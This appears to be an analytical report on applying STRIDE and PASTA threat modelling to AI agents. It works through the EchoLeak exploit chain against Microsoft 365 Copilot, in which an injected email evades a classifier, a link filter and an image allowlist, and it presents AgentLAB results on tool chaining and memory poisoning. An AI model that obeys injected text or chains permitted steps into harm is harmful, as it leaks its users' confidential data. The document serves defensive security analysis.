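# Adapting STRIDE and PASTA threat modelling to AI agents

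## STRIDE, PASTA and how an AI agent works

Threat modelling is the structured analysis of a system's design to find what could go wrong and what to do about it. Engineers do it before an attack, and preferably before they write much code, because flaws are easiest to fix at the design stage. Two established methods are STRIDE and PASTA. STRIDE, which dates from 1999 at Microsoft, is a list of six kinds of threat. PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, is a seven-stage procedure that UcedaVélez and Morana introduced in *Risk Centric Threat Modeling* (2015). Both were developed for conventional software.

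An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It plans, calls tools such as a database query or an email program, reads the results and acts again. An agent can cause a breach through a series of individually permitted steps, and it may act differently on the same input from one run to the next. Security engineers disagree about how much of the older methods still applies to such systems. Some propose new categories or layers. Others hold that the six STRIDE categories still work if analysts apply them along the whole route of an attack rather than to one part of the system at a time. Judging between these views requires knowing what the methods prescribe, which is easiest to see on a system without AI.

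### Four questions and a diagram

Most modern threat modelling can be reduced to four questions, which Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. The first is "What are we working on?", which a team answers by describing the system, usually with a drawing. The second is "What can go wrong?", which teams use STRIDE or an alternative method to answer. The third is "What are we going to do about it?" A team may fix the problem, drop the feature, pass the risk to somebody else or accept it. The fourth is "Did we do a good job?", which covers both the findings and the time they took.

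In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), Shostack explains that he prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to analyse everything, including parts that it finished long ago and cannot easily change. He notes in a footnote that some practitioners fear this narrower scope will miss "compositional threats", which show only when somebody looks at the whole. He replies that ever wider views produce a smaller share of findings that anyone can act on. This is a fair point for ordinary software, but it applies differently to an agent whose tools belong to half a dozen teams.

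The usual drawing is a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues in Microsoft's developer magazine, includes one for an invented company, Fabrikam. Salespeople's laptops send accounting files to a server, where a process collects and analyses them and stores the results in a database used to produce a weekly report for the company. A rectangle stands for an outside party (a person or another system), a circle for a process, two parallel lines for a data store and an arrow for a data flow. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where data or control passes between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. Fabrikam's runs between the laptops and the server.

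Their first drawing shows data entering the analysis database but nobody reading it, because the customer never mentioned any readers. Readers matter for security, even if a designer might consider them out of scope, because anyone who reads the figures can also leak them. The corrected drawing adds a reader and shows everything on the laptop side as plain rectangles, because an attacker can bypass the company's accounting program and send the server anything. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, a current training text, requires authentication, authorisation and validation for every data flow across a trust boundary, such as the one between the laptop and the server.

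### STRIDE

In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed that all Microsoft product teams check their designs against the same six types of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. The text ran in an internal journal and did not become public for over a decade, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*. Hernan and colleagues pair each type with the security property it violates, and most of the examples below follow their discussion of the sales system.

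| Threat | Property it violates | In the sales system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: a false claim of identity | Authentication | A rogue program poses as the collection process and receives the salespeople's files |
| Tampering: an unauthorised change to data | Integrity | Someone adds a false entry to the list of sales systems |
| Repudiation: a denial that nobody can refute | Non-repudiation | A salesperson overwrites earlier figures and denies it |
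| Information disclosure: data reaches people who should not have it | Confidentiality | A competitor reads the files in transit |
| Denial of service: the system stops serving its users | Availability | An attacker blocks the server on the last day of the quarter |
| Elevation of privilege: someone gains rights beyond those he holds | Authorisation | An attacker gets the collection process to run his own code |

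The 1999 text is broader than the six labels suggest. Kohnfelder and Garg count it as tampering when an attacker causes a trusted party to modify data improperly, and as elevation of privilege when untrusted data runs as native code inside a trusted process. They also knew that attacks come in sequences, in which one minor break-in leads to another until the damage is large. Their remedy was to find the weakest link in the sequence and strengthen it.

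The classic way to apply STRIDE to a diagram is STRIDE per element, a component review in which the analyst takes each part of the diagram on its own and asks which threats apply to it. *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, a Microsoft post by the engineer Larry Osterman, explains that only some of the six threat types apply to each kind of element, and that standard mitigations exist for each type. For instance, a data flow has no rights that it could exceed, so elevation of privilege does not apply to it.

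| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | yes | | yes | | | |
| Process | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Data store | | yes | if it holds logs | yes | yes | |
| Data flow | | yes | | yes | yes | |

The entry about logs is a later refinement. Logs are the main defence against repudiation, so an attack on them can support a repudiation attack, as Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* (2007) points out. The server side of the first Fabrikam drawing has two processes, two data stores and three data flows. Leaving out the entry about logs, that makes 12 + 6 + 9 = 27 questions, each small enough for a specialist to answer. A beginner can work through the list, and two teams with the same diagram will at least ask the same questions.

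In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst examines each triple of source, data flow and destination in the diagram, such as laptop, sales file and collection process, and asks what can go wrong in that exchange. A question like "can the process tell that this file came from this laptop?" involves both ends, so it comes up more naturally here than when the analyst examines elements one at a time. But each triple covers only one hop, and an attack path, the ordered series of steps by which an attacker's input leads to harm, may span five or six.

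STRIDE's six categories allow an analyst to follow a path that long, but the classic instructions do not encourage it. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove a system is safe by showing that its parts are safe, and that threats often appear only when systems are joined together. They also note that one threat can lead to another. For example, someone who can pose as the administrator can also shut the system down. Yet they advise readers not to spend too much effort tracing all the consequences.

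In their own example, the discussion overlooks a replay threat until they finish walking through the diagram and consult a prepared list of questions about tampering with data flows. A salesperson who wants to win a trip to Hawaii could submit the same set of sales data twice, even though the data is genuine and the sender is authorised.

### Attack trees

The prepared questions in that example came from threat trees, relatives of a notation that Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, made popular. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and, below it, the steps or conditions that bring the goal about. Where any one of several steps will do, the node above them is an OR node. Where the attacker needs all of them, it is an AND node. Schneier's main example is a safe, and one corner of that tree has just three nodes:

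- Learn the combination by eavesdropping (AND)
  - Listen in on the conversation
  - Get the owner to say the combination

The attack works only if both lower steps succeed. The owner has to say the number aloud, and a microphone in the office has to pick it up. Defenders therefore need to stop only one of the two, whereas under an OR node they would have to stop every branch.

Analysts can assign values to the lowest nodes and work upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an AND node is possible only when all its children are possible, and an OR node is possible when at least one child is. If the values are costs, an AND node takes the sum of its children and an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child. For example, if a microphone costs $2,000 and tricking the owner into talking costs $5,000, eavesdropping costs $7,000. If a bribe on another branch costs $4,000, a rational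 burglar will choose the bribe. The result also depends on who is attacking, since bored graduate students, in Schneier's example, do not usually resort to blackmail.

### PASTA

PASTA makes such trees one step in a longer procedure. Its seven stages run in a fixed order, and each hands its product to the next:

1. *Define the objectives.* The team records what the application does for the business, which laws and standards apply and what a compromise would cost.
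2. *Define the technical scope.* This yields an inventory of the software, infrastructure and outside services on which the application depends.
3. *Decompose the application.* Here the data flow diagram appears, with trust boundaries, user roles and permissions.
4. *Analyse the threats.* From intelligence reports and records of earlier attacks the team picks the scenarios that are credible for this system.
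5. *Analyse vulnerabilities and weaknesses.* The team looks for flaws in design and code and matches them to the scenarios, which shows which scenarios have something to exploit.
6. *Model the attacks.* Attack trees connect the flaws to the attacker's goal, and testers try out the paths where they can.
7. *Analyse risk and impact.* The product is a ranking of the remaining risks, with countermeasures in proportion to the likely loss.

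At Fabrikam, a PASTA team would begin with the sales bonuses and quarterly figures and ask what it would cost the company if either were wrong or made public. By the fourth stage it would have identified a plausible attacker, the salesperson who wants the trip, and by the fifth a weakness he could exploit, the missing check for duplicate files. In the sixth stage it would draw an attack tree with "inflate my own sales" at the root. A STRIDE team would instead begin with the arrow between laptop and server and write "tampering" beside it.

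The case for PASTA rests mainly on that difference. UcedaVélez, in *PASTA vs. Other Threat Modeling Methodologies*, objects that "information disclosure" as a finding leaves out what information escapes, who wants it, how they would get it and how much harm the loss would do. He thinks STRIDE can still supply the list of threats for PASTA's third and fourth stages. He also heads VerSprite, which sells PASTA as a service, and his comparison favours his own method. *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter of teaching material from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a weakness he doesn't mention. A team that works from known attacks deals with threats that have occurred in practice, but it can miss those that arise from the particular design of its own system unless it deliberately looks for them.

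PASTA is also a lot of work. VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling* acknowledges that a full run, from business impact analysis to quantitative risk models, takes much more work than the outline suggests, and that the method's documentation does not define a smallest acceptable version. It also acknowledges that out-of-date diagrams limit the quality of the third stage, however careful the later stages are. STRIDE has the same weakness, since both methods need a diagram that matches the system.

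### The agent loop

Suppose Fabrikam now hands its weekly report to an agent. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. An ordinary program around it supplies the text, carries out the requests the model produces and returns the results.

On Monday a manager types a request for last week's sales report, with copies to the regional heads. The program combines this request with the operator's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and any notes from earlier sessions, and passes it all to the model as one long text. The model produces a plan, which may be only a sentence, to fetch the files first. It then produces a tool call, which is a request in a set format to run an outside function. Here the function lists the files that have arrived since the previous Monday. The surrounding program, not the model, runs the function with whatever credentials the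 company gave it, and adds the result to the text.

The model then receives the longer text and produces the next step, which may be a database query, an email to a salesperson whose file is missing, or the report itself. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the program reaches a limit on steps. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the program inserts into later sessions, so a sentence the agent read in March can affect what it does in May. Agents can also use tools that the company doesn't run, through standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

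Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. It works because the agent receives instructions and data in one text. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the agent's input. In the indirect form, it arrives through a document, an email or a tool result, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agent. For example, a dishonest salesperson at Fabrikam might write in the comment field of his accounting file that the report format has changed, that it must now include the bonus table, and that a copy should go to a certain address. The agent opens the file as part of its job, and it has permission to query the bonus table and send email. If the model treats the comment as part of its task, confidential figures leave the company and the log shows a few ordinary tool calls. EchoLeak, a data leak in which every component passed review, began with an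 email containing an indirect injection.

Older software had a related problem in SQL injection, where text from a web form ends up as part of a database command. Hernan and colleagues list it among the attacks their sales system must withstand. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than text from a tool. This helps, but a model may still follow malicious instructions in that text, and an attacker can keep rewording them until one works.

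### Assumptions under strain

Osterman's post bases per-element analysis on the claim that the threats to an element stay the same as long as the diagram is accurate and the design does not change. This is a safe assumption for the original collection process, which will still be collecting files next year. The agent that replaces it has a less fixed role. One circle in the diagram now reads files, queries databases and writes to people, and the model determines only at run time which of these it does, in what order, and what it carries from one to the next. The diagram can therefore show every tool and still omit an important route between them. PASTA analysts meet the same difficulty in the third stage, when they write down roles and permissions.

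Elevation of privilege also assumes fixed roles. The agent gained no privilege, since it already had the right to read the bonus table and send mail, but the dishonest salesperson obtained the result of a query he could not have run himself. An analyst could defend either reading, and much of the dispute over STRIDE is about which one an analyst will think of in practice. Kohnfelder and Garg describe a similar case, "privilege misuse", in which an administrator edits a document from an untrusted source while logged on with full rights. They placed it outside the six types, among the threats that software alone cannot fully address, and asked customers to deal with it through policy. An agent with broad permissions and a stream of outside documents is constantly in that administrator's position.

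Both methods also assume that a system can tell data from instructions, or that engineers can make it do so once they find where it fails. The salesperson's file passes every check at the trust boundary: the sender is genuine, he may submit files, and the comment field contains plain English, as expected. The nearest entry in the 1999 text covers untrusted data that runs as native code. It was written with buffer overruns in mind, where an overlong input spills into memory, the machine executes it, and a programmer can repair the faulty line. An injected sentence never becomes native code, so an analyst who reads the entry literally may find no place for prompt injection, while one who reads it broadly will file it there and move on. In PASTA, the problem appears at the fifth stage, where the team looks for the flaw behind a threat. The flaw here is the model's normal way of handling text,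 and a review of the code around the model can find nothing wrong.

The least visible assumption is that the system behaves repeatably. Hernan and colleagues warn designers not to dismiss a failure that would occur by chance once in a billion times, because an attacker will set up the exact conditions that trigger it. Their warning depends on the same conditions producing the same failure. Agents are nondeterministic, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs, and a malicious file that does nothing on one run may work on the next. A simulated attack that fails once in PASTA's sixth stage is therefore weak evidence of safety. Schneier's labels "possible" and "impossible" fit such a system badly, but his attack trees also accept a probability of success at each node, and VerSprite describes PASTA trees with a probability on every branch. Estimating these probabilities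 is laborious, because somebody has to run the same attack many times and repeat the exercise whenever the supplier changes the model.

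## EchoLeak: a data leak in which every component passed review

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. It let an outsider steal a company's confidential data by sending an employee one email, which the employee did not have to open. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which finished fixing it in May. On 11 June Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Christian Schneider, a security architect, uses EchoLeak to argue that a system can leak data even when a review of each component finds nothing wrong. Others reply that engineers have known about this type of attack since the 1980s and that STRIDE can account for it.

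### How the data left

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches everything that employee has permission to read: the mailbox, Teams chats, Office files, and the company's OneDrive and SharePoint storage. It adds the passages it finds to the question, and the language model answers from the combined text. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone who knows an employee's address can add text to that employee's mailbox by sending an email.

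Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how his team at Aim built the attack. They wrote an email that contained instructions but read like normal office correspondence, and Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts did not flag it. They also designed the email to match many questions, so that a search would eventually retrieve it. The model then received the email together with internal documents. It followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server.

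Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the incident, that Copilot cannot send email by itself, so the data left through the chat window. Copilot's answer contained the address as the location of an image, which the window tried to load as soon as it displayed the answer. Microsoft had two more defences. A filter removed links to outside sites from answers, but it missed the link format that Aim used. A browser policy allowed images only from a list of 29 entries, most of them Microsoft's own domains, but Aim's researchers found a service on the list that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted that service, which then contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data as part of the address. The employee saw at most what looked like a broken image. The answer also did not name the email as a source, because the email contained an instruction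 to leave it out.

According to Ravia, anything in the model's context could leak this way, including the chat history and every document the search had fetched. The search returned only documents that were relevant to the employee's question and that the employee had permission to read, so the attacker could not browse the company's files at will.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody exploited it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw three days after publication, according to the CVE record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers against a real product, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit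 of its kind.

The CVE record gives two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Both scorers found that the attacker needs no account and no help from the user, and that the loss of confidentiality is high. They differ mainly over scope, which is whether a flaw in one component does damage in another component under a different security authority. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak did this, while the NVD judged that it did not. That difference alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the rest comes from a slight loss of integrity that only Microsoft counted.

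The repair closed one route but did not solve the general problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later demonstration, *Shadowleak*, that used a similar email against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to Gmail. The agent could browse the web, so it visited the attacker's address itself from the provider's servers, and the request might not have appeared in any log on the victim's side. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed three more critical information disclosure flaws in its Copilot products in May 2026 and again fixed them on its own servers.

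### Each component on its own

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) imagines a team reviewing an assistant like Copilot one component at a time. He divides the assistant into email intake, retrieval, the planner (the language model that interprets the request) and the tool connectors, and suggests how each might pass review.

- *Email intake.* The attacker writes from his own address, so he is not spoofing anybody. Nobody alters the message on its way, and it reaches the right mailbox. A mailbox is supposed to accept mail from strangers.
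- *Retrieval.* The search runs with the employee's permissions and returns only what the employee may read. The email is in the employee's own mailbox, so returning it discloses nothing.
- *Planner.* Only employees can query the model, and an outsider can't edit its standing instructions. It gives nobody new rights.
- *Tool connectors.* These offer a fixed list of functions and check permissions on every call. In Copilot's case they cannot even send mail.

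Each of these answers is correct. The reviewer asks whether an outsider can get into the retrieval component. The outsider can't, but text they wrote can still enter it.

Some published analyses state an assumption that makes it easy for every component to pass review. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies STRIDE per element to a healthcare assistant and divides it into eight zones of trust. It treats flows between zones as possible attack paths, but assumes that flows within a zone are secure because the parts trust one another. If an analyst drew Copilot that way, with a single zone for all company data, the email would cross a boundary only once, when it arrived in the mailbox, and would then count as one of the company's own documents. Analysts who start with components can also examine how threats combine. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), also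 about a healthcare assistant, lists threats at each interface and then links them in attack–defence trees, which add the defender's measures to an attack tree.

Component reviews can also catch prompt injection. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies STRIDE to five components of systems that use MCP. For the language model, it uses a list of known threats from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Most of its findings fall under tampering and information disclosure, and prompt injection is among the most common. A reviewer with the same list would have correctly written "prompt injection" beside Copilot's model. But that entry would not have shown that a stranger's email could reach the model, or that the chat window could send the result out of the company. The paper also treats every trust boundary as a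 checkpoint that stops a compromise from spreading to other components, but EchoLeak passed three checkpoints that Microsoft had built for this purpose.

Schneider's four components also leave out the parts where the data escaped: the chat window, the link filter and the service that fetched the outside address. A reviewer who had put the chat window in the diagram would have had to ask whether its requests could disclose information. This is an ordinary STRIDE question about a data flow, and it could have exposed the last part of the attack without tracing a path. The imagined review therefore fails partly because its diagram is incomplete, which would weaken any method.

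### The same categories along the path

If the team instead follows the email from the mailbox to the attacker's server, four of the six categories apply:

| Point on the path | Category | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the text from which the model works | Tampering | A person without an account changes what the assistant does |
| The model searches internal documents for secrets, as the email instructs | Elevation of privilege | The outsider gets the benefit of the employee's right to read |
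| The answer omits the email from its sources | Repudiation | The employee cannot tell who caused the result |
| The chat window requests the address in the answer | Information disclosure | Company data reaches the attacker's server |

An analyst could add spoofing, since the model treats a stranger's sentence as the employee's request, but the sender never pretends to be anyone else. Denial of service does not apply, and both official scores record no effect on availability.

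The entries are reasonable. The first row is close to Kohnfelder and Garg's own broad reading of tampering. Reddy and Gujral describe the second as a novel form of privilege escalation, and they link the missing source to failures of logging and monitoring. The CVE record is titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and information disclosure is a STRIDE category.

The two reviews differ in whose rights the analyst considers. Retrieval passes on its own because the employee may read everything it returns. When reviewing the attack path, the analyst also has to ask whose wishes the search results will serve, and the answer now includes the sender of the email. Schneider also concludes that an attack of this kind looks compliant if a team applies STRIDE to each component, but not if the team applies it to the attack path. He therefore objects largely to how analysts use STRIDE.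 He does not propose new threat categories, but offers five zones of an agent's activity as a guide for tracing such paths.

The table was made with hindsight, however, after Aim had found the path. A team at the design stage would have had to pick it out from many. Ravia names five places that Copilot searches, and the browser policy had 29 entries, which makes 5 × 29 = 145 combinations of entrance and exit, without counting the steps in between. The team would have less work if it started with the exits and asked, for each of the 29, whether outside text could influence what goes through it. One of those questions would have led to the service that Aim used, provided the person answering knew that the service could fetch outside addresses.

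### Testing Schneider's three patterns

Schneider names three patterns that STRIDE, in his view, does not naturally capture. They fit EchoLeak to different degrees.

He calls the first "semantic state accumulation", meaning that an attacker's text remains in the system and shapes the agent's later reasoning. He argues that STRIDE has no category for an attacker's intent that lies dormant. The email did lie dormant in the mailbox until somebody asked a suitable question, but it was an ordinary stored message. Ravia reports that the attack also worked within a single question and answer, so it did not depend on the model remembering anything. An analyst can find this part of EchoLeak by asking the standard tampering question of who can write to a data store and who relies on its contents. The pattern would fit better if the agent had paraphrased the instruction in its own notes and acted on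 it weeks later, when nobody could easily tell that it came from outside.

The second pattern, "cross-zone causality", is a chain of causes that runs across several components. In Schneider's version, the input biases retrieval, retrieval shifts the planner's goal, the planner calls a tool, and the data leaves. EchoLeak fits this pattern well except for the tool call. Aim tailored the email to the search engine, the search results changed what the model tried to do, and the model's answer changed what the browser requested. None of Copilot's tools sent the data. Displaying the answer leaked it, a step that Schneider's chain leaves out.

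EchoLeak only partly fits Schneider's third pattern, the abuse of legitimate functions, where an attacker combines permitted actions into something harmful. He writes that every step in such an attack works as designed. That is true of the middle of EchoLeak, since Copilot is supposed to search mail, combine it with documents and pick out what matters. But Microsoft designed the classifier to stop injected prompts, the link filter to remove outside links and the browser policy to keep requests on approved domains, and all three failed. Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain and describes the evasion of the browser policy as a traditional one.

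The claim that every component had passed review is Schneider's reconstruction. In February 2026 he wrote only that a typical component review "might conclude" that each part was in order. By September he was stating as fact that every component had passed its security review, in the abstract of a conference talk, *Vier grüne Häkchen, trotzdem gehackt* ("Four green ticks, hacked anyway") (Schneider, 2026). Neither Microsoft's advisory nor the accounts by Ravia and by Reddy and Gujral mention such a review. The reconstruction is plausible, since Microsoft did ship the product, but it is not evidence that a real team applied STRIDE to these components and missed the attack.

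### The case for keeping STRIDE

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, a guide from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues instead that AI leaves STRIDE itself intact but breaks the idea that systems have fixed roles. An agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an external entity at once. It may be a trusted insider to one part of the system while another part should treat it as a possibly hostile outsider.

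The guide's example is an agent that books flights for a company's employees. In the simplest version, the agent only looks up approved vendors and travel profiles in an internal database. Bishop Fox applies all six STRIDE categories to it without difficulty and concludes that an ordinary program in its place would face much the same threats. This slightly understates the agent's risk, because an ordinary program would not obey an instruction hidden in a vendor's record. Still, an agent that reports only to one employee can do limited damage. In a larger version, the agent also uses outside vendors' systems and can write to the database of travel approvals. Someone might then persuade it to approve a trip. The guide classes this as tampering under STRIDE and as excessive permissions under MAESTRO, a framework that divides an AI system into seven layers, and recommends using both frameworks.

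The same Bishop Fox text also claims that STRIDE "breaks down" for agents because they play several roles, which is not quite consistent with its earlier statement. The two are compatible if the earlier one is about STRIDE's categories and this one is about how they are usually applied. The practical advice that follows is to treat an agent as a potential insider threat, like an employee who may be working for somebody else.

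That advice would have changed Copilot's diagram. If the assistant is not fully trusted, its answer crosses a trust boundary on the way to the chat window and needs validation there. The chat window would then have to treat an address in an answer as no safer than an address in a stranger's email. Microsoft did filter the answers, so it had evidently seen part of this risk, but a filter that looks for known forms of a link is weaker than a rule that the window loads nothing from addresses in an answer. The drawback is that when every part of a system treats the agent as untrusted, each of the agent's flows needs a check, and users may find the assistant much less useful.

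STRIDE per interaction comes closer to the path without requiring the analyst to know it in advance. When the model sends an answer to the chat window, the analyst would ask whether the window can distinguish an address that comes from the employee's request from one that comes from somebody else's text, which it cannot. When the browser sends an image request to the approved service, the analyst would ask whether the service passes requests on to outsiders. Asking either question could have stopped the leak, but neither explains how a company secret got into the address, because the cause lies two or three exchanges earlier.

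*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) narrows this gap with a small addition to each STRIDE threat, recording the boundary, the attacker's data that crosses it, and the privileged operation that later follows. As a result, it splits tampering into two categories, depending on whether the attacker's data enters where the software assembles the prompt or where it starts tools, because different components would have to stop each kind. For EchoLeak, the prompt's record would have read roughly "email from any sender", followed by "search of everything the employee may read". A reviewer who saw those entries side by side would probably have asked for a control between them.

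The idea that an attacker can borrow someone else's authority is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to any file there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user named the system's billing file, in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data.

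The obvious fixes fail, as Aarhus University (2023) explains in its teaching slides on the case. Barring the compiler from writing to the system directory would block users with a legitimate reason to write there. Protecting the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed. Hardy argued that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, and did not keep them separate. He preferred to use capabilities, tokens that combine the name of a resource with the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and only someone who already had a token for the billing file could give it that one.

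Copilot was a confused deputy in this sense. It had the employee's right to read, and it took instructions from both the employee and a stranger. Ravia similarly compares it to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. A STRIDE analyst who knew Hardy's paper could have described the core of EchoLeak before language models existed, and would have filed it under elevation of privilege. The details weren't new either. Willison (2025), a developer who has written about prompt injection for years, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those attacks all relied on a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". These precedents also support using PASTA, whose fourth stage has the team study earlier attacks on similar systems.

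In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The deputy is inherently confusable because the model cannot tell instructions from data. The Record notes that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. Capabilities, one of those fixes, work because the system can see which token came from whom, but the text that a model receives carries no such tokens. The NCSC advises limiting the likelihood and the damage of prompt injection and, where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, considering not using a language model at all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

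Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks and related this to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input must not influence trusted actions. Ordinary software around the model can still enforce a rough version of that requirement without interpreting the text, if it records where each passage came from. Reddy and Gujral propose one such rule, under which an assistant answers from internal sources by default and includes outside mail only when the user explicitly asks for it. They argue that EchoLeak would then fail by design, but their table of defences marks the rule as a failure against the final leak. Their argument is more reliable than the table here, because the attack needed every one of its steps and the rule removes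 an early one. The table is also theoretical, since they ran no experiments.

### The gaps between components

Microsoft has since moved towards the path view. In February 2026 it published *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, guidance for teams that build such systems. The guidance reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components, where nobody explicitly enforces intent and control, than at their most obvious boundaries. It gives no figures for this and does not mention EchoLeak, so the claim is an experienced company's judgement rather than a measured result. However, STRIDE originated at Microsoft, so the company has little reason to exaggerate the method's limits.

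Much of Microsoft's advice concerns architecture, such as marking untrusted text, restricting an agent's access to tools, keeping lists of permitted outside calls, and checking outputs before data leaves the system. Copilot had versions of the last two in 2025, and Aim got past both. The guidance adds that teams should expect such controls to fail sometimes, and should also limit what an attacker gains when they do.

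It also changes how teams should rank their findings. Risk managers traditionally multiply impact by likelihood, so a severe but rare failure drops down the list. Microsoft points out that an event with a one-in-a-million chance per interaction may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. It therefore advises teams to prioritise by impact and to use likelihood only when choosing a response. This matters for an attack like EchoLeak, for which Ravia gives no success rate. The attack might fail nine times out of ten, but an attacker can send the email to a thousand employees.

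The most concrete proposal, from Microsoft, is to treat the step that assembles the prompt as a security boundary. Microsoft also wants teams to regard every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. In Copilot, prompt assembly combined the stranger's email with the company's documents, and Schneider's four-part review has no entry for this step. If a team had drawn it as a separate process between the mailbox and the model, even STRIDE per element would have required the team to ask who could tamper with the text there.

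## AgentLAB: harmless tool calls that add up to harm

EchoLeak was one attack on one product, found by specialists who were looking for it, so it cannot show whether permitted steps often add up to harm. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. This benchmark tests attacks on agents built on six language models, using 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, including a web shop and an office workspace with email, a calendar and cloud storage.

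The benchmark has five types of attack, all carried out over several turns. In two of them, the attacker is the agent's own user. In intent hijacking, the user persuades the agent to carry out a harmful task as a whole. In tool chaining, the user divides the task into tool calls that each look harmless and asks for them one after another. In the other three types, the attacker controls something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and uses it to add a task (task injection), shift the agent's goal gradually (objective drifting) or plant false notes in its memory (memory poisoning). *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original tool-chaining test and found that agents were more likely to do harm when the request came in harmless-looking pieces.

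The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the user was the attacker. The last two columns each show tool chaining against an agent with a different defence.

| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Chaining, with a safety reminder | Chaining, with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 81.5% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 76.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
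| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |

Averaged over the six models, tool chaining succeeded in about 91% of cases and intent hijacking in 56%. The gap was largest for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models that were hardest to persuade. Their training to refuse harmful tasks evidently helped less when no single request looked harmful.

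Jiang and colleagues compare long attacks directly with one-shot attacks only for task injection. The long attacks raised the success rate from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both versions every time. For tool chaining, the closest they come to this comparison is in selecting harmful tasks that GPT-5.1, acting as a monitor, consistently refused. An agent built on the same model then carried out 94.6% of the tool-chaining tasks piece by piece.

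These rates are per attack, and each attack could take up to 20 turns. The attacker was a language model that reworded its requests when it made no progress, and another model judged whether the attack had succeeded. The paper's overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1 is wrong, because the model's rates for the five attack types average 60.2%.

Both defences in the table were designed for single requests. The reminder stresses safety in the agent's standing instructions, and Llama Guard is a classifier that flags adversarial prompts. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reminder cut the success rate of intent hijacking from 27.2% to 6.9%, but that of tool chaining only to 57.9%. Llama Guard did better against tool chaining, although about half or more of the attacks still succeeded on most models. Oddly, Llama Guard made little difference to intent hijacking. A classifier that inspects prompts should find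 little to flag in a series of harmless ones, so some of the steps probably looked less harmless than the definition of tool chaining requires. Llama Guard may also have blocked legitimate requests, which the comparison does not count.

### Newer models and real projects

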